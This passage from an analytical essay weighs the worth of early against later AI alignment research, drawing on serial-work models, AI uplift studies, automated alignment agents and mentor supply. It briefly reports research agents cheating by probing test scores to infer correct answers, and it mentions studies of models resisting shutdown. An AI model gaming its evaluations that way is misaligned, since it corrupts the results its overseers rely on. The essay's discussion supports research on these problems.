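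Other studies had found the opposite, and the results depended heavily on how researchers measured output. One team at ETH Zurich had concluded that output rises faster than team size, and a second team there had concluded that it rises more slowly. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each team's method to the other's projects. Under the first team's method, output still rose faster than team size in 55 of the second team's 58 projects. Under the second team's method, it rose more slowly than team size in 130 of the 159 projects that could be assessed from the first team's sample. The first method left out periods in which team size seemed to make little difference. The second probably credited a project's few founders with code written before the project went public.

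On balance, large software teams probably get less out of each member. But none of these studies compares a project's finishing date with the date it would have finished without the new staff. QSM, which sells software-estimation tools, found in its own data that large teams did not take notably longer than average, though their quality was lower and their costs were higher. Brooks's law may hold for some late projects, but it is weak evidence that a research field slows down when people join, especially since new people can join different projects.

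### Soares's four 25-year chunks

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment needs a lot of serial work, and he illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 of them can be done in parallel, in chunks of five years. This would take 180 people five years. More realistically, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
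- The other 100 form four chunks of 25 serial years each. People can work on the four chunks side by side, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

If work on all four chunks starts now and AGI is 26 years away, all four will be finished with a year to spare, but if AGI is 24 years away, each will be a year short. Soares was criticising alignment researchers who also speed up AI. In his model, losing those two years is fatal even if the field gets all 900 years of parallel research in return.

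A late start has the same effect. If AGI is 26 years away and nobody begins the serial chunks for two years, even a million people cannot finish them in the remaining 24 years, so the exchange rate between early and late researcher-years has no finite value for this work.

The value of the early years is still limited. Once four people are working on the four chunks, a fifth adds nothing to that work in any year. Starting two years earlier also matters only if AGI arrives between 25 and 27 years after the earlier start, because both starts are too late if it comes sooner and early enough if it comes later. Someone who thought AGI equally likely to arrive in each of the next 50 years would see a 4% chance of it arriving in those two years. The earlier start would therefore add at most four percentage points to the chance of success, even though no amount of later work could replace it.

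Soares called 25 years "pretty fast" for this kind of work. If AGI arrives within the next decade, as Qureshi considers plausible, work that takes 25 years would not be finished in time even if someone had started it in 2015. Early serial work could still have made a difference if it takes less time than that, perhaps ten or fifteen years.

Soares expects the serial part to be mostly theory. He doubts that anyone could have produced Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without spending several years alone rethinking the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation learns those ideas well enough to see their flaws. If alignment needs three rounds of this, even a huge field could not fit them into five years. By contrast, many people can study the behavior of existing AI systems at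 once. If Soares is right, and alignment turns out to need a theory of agent foundations, early years spent on that theory are the most likely to be irreplaceable.

One reader objected that engineering speeds up enormously in wartime. Another replied that engineers can divide up a problem only after somebody has worked out what would solve it, and that alignment had not reached that stage. People also may not know which theory they need until they see the results of parallel experiments. In that case, favouring the work that looks most serial could mean spending years on the wrong problem.

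### Whether research leaders "stack"

Soares also argues that people who can lead alignment research don't "stack", because each one sets off in a new direction, so a team with four times as many of them would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his view, Yudkowsky and Christiano gain little from each other's programmes, and the arrival of John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy did not much speed up anyone already in the field. A leader may find one or two close collaborators, and with good support might work about twice as fast. Soares has tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, without success.

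This is an informed insider's impression of a handful of people, and selection may explain part of it. Someone able to lead who chose to work on Christiano's agenda would probably look like a member of his team, and so would not count as a new leader. Soares also points out that Napoleon never found other generals like himself and that Steve Jobs never found a worthy successor. Those cases suggest that some people are hard to replace, but they don't show whether two capable researchers can help each other.

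Several readers blamed the field's circumstances. One said a good researcher should expect to fail at first when coordinating people, since management is a different skill. Another blamed the forums where alignment researchers publish, which reward people for inventing their own concepts. In academic journals, authors are usually expected to show how their work builds on others' work, whether or not they enjoy it.

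A reader with experience in academia guessed that only one in every 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers have enough in common, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive. If so, the lack of stacking may be due to the field's small size. One would expect no good matches among the 45 pairs that ten leaders can form, but between 5 and 25 among the 4,950 pairs that a hundred can form. The guess is rough, but it implies that stacking should become more common as a field grows. Soares's observations can't rule that out, because they come from a very small field.

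### How quickly an approach can succeed

Adding researchers may bring an answer sooner even if they never help each other, because only one of them has to succeed. Soares considered a case in which every leader's approach works, but only after 30 years. Adding leaders then does not bring the first success any sooner. He called this a "crappy toy model" and acknowledged that real approaches would take different lengths of time, so more leaders would help somewhat.

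One reader replied that the time should be random. Suppose each approach has the same chance of succeeding in every year, with an average wait of 30 years. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that one approach has not succeeded after t years is e^(−t/30). If n approaches are independent, the chance that none has succeeded is that number raised to the power n, or e^(−nt/30). The time to the first success is therefore also exponential, with an average of 30/n years. With ten approaches, the first success takes three years on average, the same time ten people would take if they could divide a 30-year job perfectly between them.

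The reply depends on letting an approach succeed almost immediately. Computer scientists have studied what happens without that assumption, because they often run many copies of a randomised search and stop when one finds the answer. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, give the formula for a search that takes at least x₀, followed by an exponential wait averaging 1/λ. With n copies, the expected time to the first success is

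x₀ + 1/(nλ)

Extra copies shorten the wait but don't change the minimum time. For approaches that each take 30 years on average, the expected number of years to the first success is as follows.

| Minimum time per approach | 1 approach | 10 approaches | 100 approaches | Limit with unlimited approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 years | 30 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 20 years | 30 | 21 | 20.1 | 20 |
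| 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The top row is the reader's model and the bottom row is Soares's. They differ only in the minimum time, which plays the same role as the serial fraction in Amdahl's law. A minimum of three years out of 30 gives speed-ups of 9.2 for 100 approaches and 9.9 for 1,000, as in the earlier example. Another of Soares's readers simulated many risky bets with a few very large payoffs and found that the best result improved roughly in proportion to the number of bets. This reader agreed that Soares would still be right if each bet needed a minimum time to pay off.

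The minimum also determines the exchange rate between early and late researcher-years. Without a minimum, a researcher-year adds the same amount whenever it is worked before AGI arrives. Suppose instead that AGI is 20 years away and that each approach takes at least ten years, after which success takes a further 20 years on average. Someone who starts today has ten years in which their approach could succeed. Someone who starts in five years has only five, so it takes two such people to match one who starts today. Together they work 30 researcher-years to the early starter's 20, which is an exchange rate of 1.5. For people who start in nine years, the rate is 5.5. People who start ten or more years from now don't have time to succeed before AGI arrives, so no number of them can match one person who starts today.

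All this assumes that every approach would eventually work. Another reader thought it more likely that most directions lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which ones will work without trying them. If each has a 5% chance of being sound, ten independent directions give a 40% chance that at least one is, and fifty give 92%. More researchers would then be valuable even if each direction took decades, as long as they started in time and didn't all make the same mistake. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argued for more teams partly on these grounds, saying that existing teams might not have enough serial time and that the field should therefore pursue agendas that would not all fail for the same reason.

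The approaches also don't have to be independent. A newcomer can read about earlier attempts, including failed ones, and avoid spending years on the same dead ends. This could reduce the minimum time later researchers need, as could AI tools that speed up the individual steps. But someone has to explore the dead ends first, and they would deserve part of the credit for a quick later success. Soares himself suggested that the right path might be visible only to people who grew up with their predecessors' partial successes and failures. In that case, each generation has to build on the one before, even though each researcher works alone.

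The history of science could help settle how long the minimum is, but the existing evidence is limited. Several of Soares's readers pointed out that other sciences accumulate knowledge, and one recalled great successes by large groups of brilliant people. Another answered that we remember the Apollo programme and forget the nuclear-powered rockets and space planes that took years of effort and never flew. A third thought new fields usually need 30 to 40 years to mature, because younger researchers take decades to develop serious criticisms of the founders. None of these readers collected cases systematically.

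Mathematics offers some data, since we often know when a problem was posed and when it was solved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled. They could not reject an exponential model in which each conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled each year, for an average wait of 100 years. This fits the reply to Soares, but other distributions fitted about as well. The list also seemed to be missing many conjectures that were settled quickly, so they excluded times under 20 years when fitting the models. The data therefore cannot show whether settling a conjecture takes a minimum of five or ten years, the range that matters most if AGI may be close.

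These dates also count from when someone stated the problem, but the models count from when someone began the approach that worked. A better study would record when each serious attempt on a problem began, including the failures, and how long the successful ones took. If approaches have a minimum time, very quick successes should be missing even from problems that hundreds of people attempted. Otherwise, the problems with the most independent attempts should have been solved fastest, after allowing for difficulty.

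## What later researchers know and can use

Early work helps only if its results are still useful when somebody needs them. In 2015 researchers had to guess what powerful AI would be like, and Ord calls the loss from wrong guesses nearsightedness. By 2025 they could examine the systems companies were building, experiment on them and use other people's tools.

Leaving aside any influence on what other people work on,

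value of a researcher-year = chance that its results still apply when needed × output per year

where output means what the results would be worth if they did apply. Suppose a year of research in 2015 produces one unit and has a one-in-five chance of applying. A year in 2025 produces 1.5 units, thanks to better tools, and has a four-in-five chance. The values are 0.2 and 1.2, so the exchange rate is one sixth, and ten credited later years come to a net multiplier of 60. For the two years to be worth the same, the early one would also have to influence later work by an amount worth one whole unit, five times the expected value of its own results.

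A sixfold rise over ten years is about 20% a year. The Center for AI Safety, in its models of programmes that bring people into the field, instead assumed that research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today. At that rate, one researcher-year today is worth six researcher-years worked eight years from now. If the value rises by 20% a year, it is worth only 0.23 of one, a 26-fold difference.

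The Center's main reason is that research topics often grow exponentially at first, so people who arrive early face less competition and influence more of what follows. The Center suggests that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. But the apparent multiplier already includes those extra researchers, so also applying the 20% discount would count them twice.

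### Better targets and real experiments

In 2015, alignment researchers had to allow for several very different kinds of AI, including logical reasoners, agents that learn from rewards and programs that rewrite their own code. Today most of them expect advanced AI to develop from large language models. The Center for AI Safety argues that existing models are therefore useful for studying the problem on a small scale, and that current work on honesty, transparency and dangerous capabilities will largely apply to their successors. It expects tests to stay useful longest, since a test for dishonesty needn't depend on how a system works inside. But the next generation of AI may surprise people in 2026 as language models surprised people in 2015, so today's work isn't certain to apply either.

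Researchers can also observe problems they once had to imagine. In 2015, for example, no system could converse well enough to flatter its user, but now anyone can download a small language model and measure how often it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

Real systems can make research slower, though. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes an agenda that moved from toy models to real ones. Before the move, researchers were trying minor variants of an algorithm in experiments that took less than an hour and gave fairly clear results. Afterward, experiments took more than three hours and gave less clear results, so researchers had to think harder about which ones to run. In the formula, the move raised the chance of applying but lowered output per year.

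Later researchers also inherit concepts, which can save more time than software does. For example, a newcomer can now learn in an afternoon that "reward hacking" means exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success, instead of having to discover the problem after misleading results.

### What carried over from before 2018

Learning from human preferences is the clearest case of early work that later researchers used. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip looked better, and trained the program on their choices. Five years later OpenAI used much the same method, with written responses in place of video clips, to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

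*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from 2016, has a more mixed record. Researchers now routinely test language models for reward hacking, one of the problems it described. Another was harmful side effects, which it illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that lets it finish faster. Researchers later designed penalties for such side effects and tested them mostly in tiny simulated worlds, but these penalties have played little visible part in training language models.

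Much of MIRI's mathematics has no use in current systems. Its best-known result, logical induction (2016), is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them, but it is far too slow to run on real problems. In 2015 MIRI researchers also looked for a goal that would give an agent no incentive either to prevent people from switching it off or to make them do it. None of their proposals met all their conditions. AI companies now study the same question without that mathematics, by testing whether language models resist being switched off.

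Whether agent foundations has failed to transfer depends on what transfer means. Researchers who work on current models usually mean that a method runs on those models and improves their behaviour. Supporters of agent foundations mean that a result will still hold for a system much more capable than its makers, and no such system exists to test it on. By the supporters' standard, learning from human preferences hasn't yet transferred either. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that it will: people's approval doesn't show that an answer is right on tasks where their judgement is systematically wrong. They also doubt that debate will work in its existing form. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, was the first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate.

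Ten years without a practical use are still some evidence against a theory. Suppose someone gave agent foundations a 20% chance of ever applying in practice, and a 50% chance of showing a use by now if it ever would. Seeing none should lower their 20% to about 11%. A supporter who also started at 20%, but expected only a 10% chance of a use by now, would drop to about 18%. So the two sides can agree about the record and still disagree about what it shows, because they had different views of how soon the theory would prove useful.

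### How much AI helps researchers

Later researchers have the recent advantage of AI assistance, and how much it helps has changed quickly. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) ran a similar experiment from August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers left some tasks out of the experiment that they didn't want to do without AI.

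In early 2026 METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long and doesn't matter much to the project. The exchange rate depends on value, so the value figures are the relevant ones. Even they may be too high, since developers in the early 2025 experiment overestimated by 40 percentage points how much AI helped them.

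Newer AI models help researchers more than older ones. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Every participant used AI, so the speed-up over working without it was presumably larger.

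METR also spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figures describe progress in making models more capable, mostly on tasks with clear answers.

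If AI doubles what an alignment researcher produces in a year, the later year in the example is worth 2.4 units instead of 1.2, and the exchange rate falls from one sixth to one twelfth. But not every researcher gains equally. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said that senior engineers use AI tools far more effectively than junior ones. Senior engineers notice and fix poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and end up with tangled code that somebody has to rewrite. These are impressions from interviews, but if they are right, doubling the value of every later year would overstate what AI adds to a field with many newcomers.

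### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI agents can also do some alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, which stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

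The gap exaggerates the difference in ability, because the agents were free to invent methods while the people were only adjusting old ones. The agents' results also transferred poorly. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted, such as working out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

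A second experiment covered more of the problems that companies worry about. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For seven of these faults, they also collected proposals from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours each to propose a method for one fault. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on each of the seven, and the agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This comparison also favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts.

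Chen and colleagues also started some agents from the human proposals, and these agents did no better than the ones that chose their own starting points. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each was given a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, they converged on a few ideas. In both studies, there was apparently little need for an expert to tell the agents which method to use, but it sometimes helped to have someone make sure they didn't all try the same one.

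People still chose the problem and the measure of success in both experiments. Current AI also does worse when a task is less tidy. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Whether AI can shorten serial work

If AI can do years of theoretical work in days, Soares's case for starting early becomes much weaker. Mathematical results from late 2026 suggest that it sometimes can. Retraction Watch reported that manuscripts OpenAI posted in October contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore got results on a little over 9% of them. Hisano and Sornette estimated that mathematicians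 settle about 1% of famous conjectures a year, and at that rate the same share would take about ten years. The comparison is loose, since some of the 372 results are partial and the problems came from a different list.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, along with a computer-checkable version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs at the time. The problem, open since the late 1970s, is whether certain formulas are too complicated to calculate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. An AI therefore doesn't necessarily need decades of serial work to solve a problem that people couldn't solve in more than 45 years.

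These systems started from problems that people had already stated precisely, using concepts that mathematicians had developed over decades. Soares expected much of the serial work in alignment to consist of finding such concepts. Suppose that in one of his 25-year chunks, researchers spend 15 years on proofs that a computer can check and ten years deciding which concepts to use. If AI makes the proofs ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, the chunk takes 11.5 years. Ten early years of proving are then worth one later year, but the years spent on concepts are as hard to replace as before.

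Experiments may now be harder to speed up than proofs. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that training a model involves calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. AIs doing research also have to divide up the work and combine their results. They may do this better than people because they can share everything they know instantly, though copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

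Much of alignment has no equivalent of a proof checker. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, but judging whether its definition of an "agent" describes a real AI system is fuzzy. So is judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it has real power.

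People also get fuzzy questions wrong, sometimes for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Physicists had time to correct this mistake, but a mistaken judgement that an AI is safe may come to light only after a company has released it. Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated research could make such mistakes harder to find, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If they are right, AI could produce a lot of alignment research without making its conclusions much more reliable.

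This may also cause safety research to fall behind capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, because those areas have clearer feedback and depend more on engineering. The forecast is based on only about a week of thinking, but Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about feedback in more detail.

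### If AI does most of the work

By one crude measure, AI labour already exceeds human labour at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day a person worked, up from less than one before June. A day of running time is not the same as a day of a person's output, and people still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

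If AI eventually adds 100 times as much alignment research as people have done, or about 220,000 researcher-years on top of 2,200, an early year of direct research keeps only about a hundredth of its value in Cotton-Barratt's first model. A later researcher who directs 100 agents may still accomplish a great deal, because they can use a hundred years of other labour in each year of their own.

Work that improves everybody's research holds its value much better than direct research. If choosing a better problem or a better test makes all alignment research 0.1% more useful, that is worth about two researcher-years when the field's total is 2,200, and about 220 once AI has raised the total to 220,000. In Cotton-Barratt's model, both improvements raise the chance of success by the same amount, because the gain depends on the percentage. AI's contribution therefore makes early work on direction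 more valuable relative to early direct research, even if its absolute value stays the same.

Wen and colleagues expect designing tests to become the main bottleneck, because agents will pursue whatever a test rewards, including its mistakes. This doesn't mean that researchers in 2015 had the most valuable opportunity, since someone who designs a test in 2026 knows far more about the systems that agents will study and can discard an older definition of the problem. The best time to decide what AI labour should aim at may be shortly before it becomes abundant. Researchers in 2015 gain from the arrival of AI labour only if their choices last until then, as the idea of reward hacking did when Chen and colleagues included it among their ten faults.

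### What the tools owe to earlier research

But later researchers have these advantages partly because earlier ones did object-level work. Wen and colleagues took their problem and scoring method from a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, and one of their agents' most successful methods began with an existing technique for finding signs of truth inside a model. Chen and colleagues' agents started by reading the published literature, and relied on public tests that people had built by studying particular faults. Researchers probably had to study deception before anyone could design good tests for it.

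Most of these tools date from 2022 or later, so they are better evidence for the value of recent object-level work than of work from the mid-2010s. But recent researchers had predecessors too, and even modest gains add up when thousands of later years benefit. If the field grew steadily, it worked about 200 researcher-years from 2015 to 2018 and about 2,000 from 2019 to 2025. Suppose each later year is worth 1.2 units but would have been worth 0.8 without the tools and concepts from those first four years. The early researcher-years then contributed 800 units through later work, or four each, on top of the 0.2 units each that their results are worth directly. This raises the exchange rate for an early year from one sixth of a later year to 3.5 later years.

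That calculation assumes that nobody else would have produced the tools. If others would have produced them a little later, so that only a tenth of the later years would have lacked them, the credit falls to 0.4 units per early year and the exchange rate is one half.

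## Mentor shortages and the quality of later entrants

Newcomers have to learn how to use earlier researchers' work, and they mostly learn this from experienced people. A fast-growing field has few experienced people per newcomer. Later entrants may also be less able than early ones, or choose worse problems. Any of these problems would make a later researcher-year worth less than an early one, so an apparent multiplier that counts them equally would be too high.

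### How fast mentors can multiply

Mentor capacity is the number of newcomers that a field's experienced researchers can train well at one time. Suppose a field has 100 mentors and each trains three newcomers a year. Three years after finishing that year of training, a tenth of the newcomers become mentors themselves. Each mentor therefore produces 0.3 future mentors a year, and if M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

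M(t+1) = M(t) + 0.3 × M(t−3)

If the number of mentors grows by a constant factor g each year, this becomes g³ × (g − 1) = 0.3, so g is about 1.18 and the number of mentors can grow by about 18% a year. If 5% of mentors leave each year, growth falls to 15%. If a fifth of newcomers become mentors instead of a tenth, it rises to 28%.

The technical field grew by roughly 35% a year between 2015 and 2025. If the number of newcomers keeps growing at that rate while the number of mentors grows by 18% a year, newcomers per mentor will double about every five years.

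If 1,200 people enter in a year instead of 300, each mentor has twelve newcomers. A mentor who spends twelve hours a week on supervision can then give each newcomer one hour instead of four. The effect on the field depends on how much this reduces a newcomer's chance of becoming a mentor.

| Chance of becoming a mentor | New mentors from 1,200 newcomers | Yearly growth in mentors if this continues |
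|---|---|---|
| 10% (less supervision does no harm) | 120 | 42% |
| 6.5% | 78 | 33% |
| 2.5% (chance falls in proportion to supervision) | 30 | 18% |
| 1% | 12 | 9% |

In the third row, the 900 extra people add nothing to the supply of mentors, because 300 well-supervised newcomers would also have produced 30 mentors. Whoever recruited the 900 deserves credit for the research those people do, but not for anyone they might seem to train later. In the last row, the field would end up with more mentors if it turned the extra people away.

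Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, measured something close to the chance in the first column. They used records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and counted scientists as surviving in academia if they had mentored at least one person within 25 years of graduating. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40% lower for those trained in the largest quarter of research groups than for those trained in the smallest quarter.

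That is a substantial penalty, but a group 1.7 times as large would still produce at least as many future mentors. If quadrupling the number of newcomers per mentor cut their chances by 35%, the field would match the second row of the table, and mass recruitment would increase the supply of mentors. Survivors from big groups also trained more people and received more citations than survivors from small ones.

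The comparison may not carry over to alignment. Big academic groups often have postdocs who help with supervision, and the groups' leaders may attract a different kind of student. Xing and colleagues suspect that people in big groups get less of their mentor's attention, but they didn't observe how mentors spent their time. *New scientists, better mentors?* in The Scientist describes an earlier study of mathematicians, which found that students did well under mentors who trained few people and under mentors who trained many but were early in their careers. That is mildly encouraging for alignment, which has many young mentors.

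### What organisations say about supervision

People who run AI safety organisations say that supervision tightly limits how many people they can hire. In late 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS Research, mainly about hiring, at organisations that included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Many interviewees said they had promising junior applicants, and sometimes the money to hire them, but too few senior people to manage them. They expected supervision to get worse if each senior researcher took on more people.

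These organisations respond by hiring almost nobody who needs much supervision. They look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute straight away, and they rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they know. One complaint about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships, which are short paid research placements under a mentor, help because the mentor sees how a candidate works. But some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from somebody who does well only under close supervision.

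If organisations won't hire people who need training, fewer people get the experience they need to train others, and the mentor shortage lasts longer. The model leaves out this feedback.

Teichman describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and it runs a fellowship that benefits if employers value fellowships. Only a few interviews covered governance. Some large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. When a reader asked how well the predictions in a similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked.

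### Thousands of fellows

Fellowships have grown much faster than the jobs they lead to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people will probably finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many leave places unfilled.

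The review's author had worked in AI safety for four months and took the acceptance rates from her own unpublished research. The review also draws heavily on material from MATS, so it adds little independent support to the interviews. But if the figure on unfilled places is right, something other than a lack of mentors is limiting those programmes. Either few applicants meet their standard or their selection process misses people who do.

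MATS's own numbers also look odd for a field with a mentor shortage, because its number of mentors grew by 94% a year between summer 2022 and summer 2026, while its number of fellows grew by 40% a year. MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, after 115 people had applied to be mentors. By summer 2026 it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

This is probably because mentoring a fellow takes much less time than employing someone. MATS asks mentors for at least an hour a week over ten to twelve weeks, whereas a manager may have to supervise a new employee for years. Some willing mentors are also more sought after than others. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows.

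MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week and help them plan their work or get past obstacles. If this help let each mentor in the model train six newcomers as well as they would otherwise train three, the number of mentors could grow by 28% a year. A good research manager needn't be a great researcher, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find.

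Other programmes can't all match MATS's ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor. At that ratio, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need 1,700 to 2,100 mentor placements a year, and McAleese counted only about 600 technical researchers. Some mentors can take part in several programmes, but many fellows must be getting less supervision than at MATS, or less experienced supervisors.

### What a better mentor is worth

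The clearest evidence on the quality of supervisors comes from Nazi Germany, where the government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" professors in April 1933. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors (18.3%). Those 41 had produced 47% of the professors' recent work, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen mathematicians, while Munich and several other universities lost none.

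*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses these dismissals to estimate how much professors affect their doctoral students. This effect is usually hard to measure because the best students go to the best departments, but the dismissals changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students' ability. The paper studies 690 people who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938, and compares how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere.

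| Outcome | All students | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large compared with the averages. By this estimate, a student with a 19% chance of becoming a professor would have about a 9% chance in a department one standard deviation worse. If weaker mentors also halved the share of alignment newcomers who become mentors, the model's growth rate would fall from 18% to 11%.

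Waldinger measured faculty quality by citations, so the study doesn't show how much time a student needs with a supervisor. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger ruled out the higher number of students per professor as the cause, and concluded that countries should concentrate doctoral training in large programmes at a few excellent universities. That conclusion supports letting the best alignment researchers supervise more people, even though each person would get less attention.

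Some of the harm may have come from losing a supervisor partway through a thesis rather than from having a mediocre one throughout. Waldinger's design helps separate these effects because some departments lost below-average professors, which raised their average quality despite the disruption. A companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of local colleagues had no effect on established professors' productivity, though good co-authors helped them. A shortage of good mentors would therefore mostly harm newcomers, who don't yet know anyone outside their own group.

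### Whether the ablest people join first

Later entrants could contribute less even if everyone were equally well trained. Suppose the research ability of 10,000 potential alignment researchers is normally distributed. If the most able 1% join first, those 100 people average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The next 9%, who join later, average about 1.65.

If each standard deviation doubles a researcher's output, an early entrant produces about twice as much as a later one. There are nine later entrants for each early one, so an early researcher credited with nine later years, each worth about half an early one, would have a net multiplier of about 4.5. If each standard deviation quadruples output, the net multiplier is about two.

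But people may not have joined in order of ability. In 2015, joining meant taking an unfashionable idea seriously and often accepting a strange career, and most people with the necessary talent had probably never heard of the field. If readiness to join early correlates with ability at only 0.3, the two averages fall to 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. If output doubles with each standard deviation, early entrants then produce about a quarter more each than later ones.

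Later entrants could even be better. Suppose the field becomes famous and grows from 100 people to 1,000, while the pool it chooses from grows from 10,000 to a million with the same distribution of ability. If it chooses the ablest people each time, the average rises from 2.7 standard deviations above the pool's mean to 3.4, because the pool has grown faster than the field.

A respectable field can also attract people who are already good scientists. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, turned to AI safety in 2023 and later founded the research organisation LawZero, which now offers placements to MATS fellows. In the model, ten established scientists who arrive ready to mentor add as many mentors as 100 newcomers, and four years sooner. So far, few such scientists seem to have joined. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes several organisations that advise experienced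 professionals, but nothing that recruits them on the scale that student groups recruit young people.

### Evidence from selection

MATS has become much more selective. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, reported in a discussion of Kidd (2025), *AI safety undervalues founders*, that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 (5.5%) received offers.

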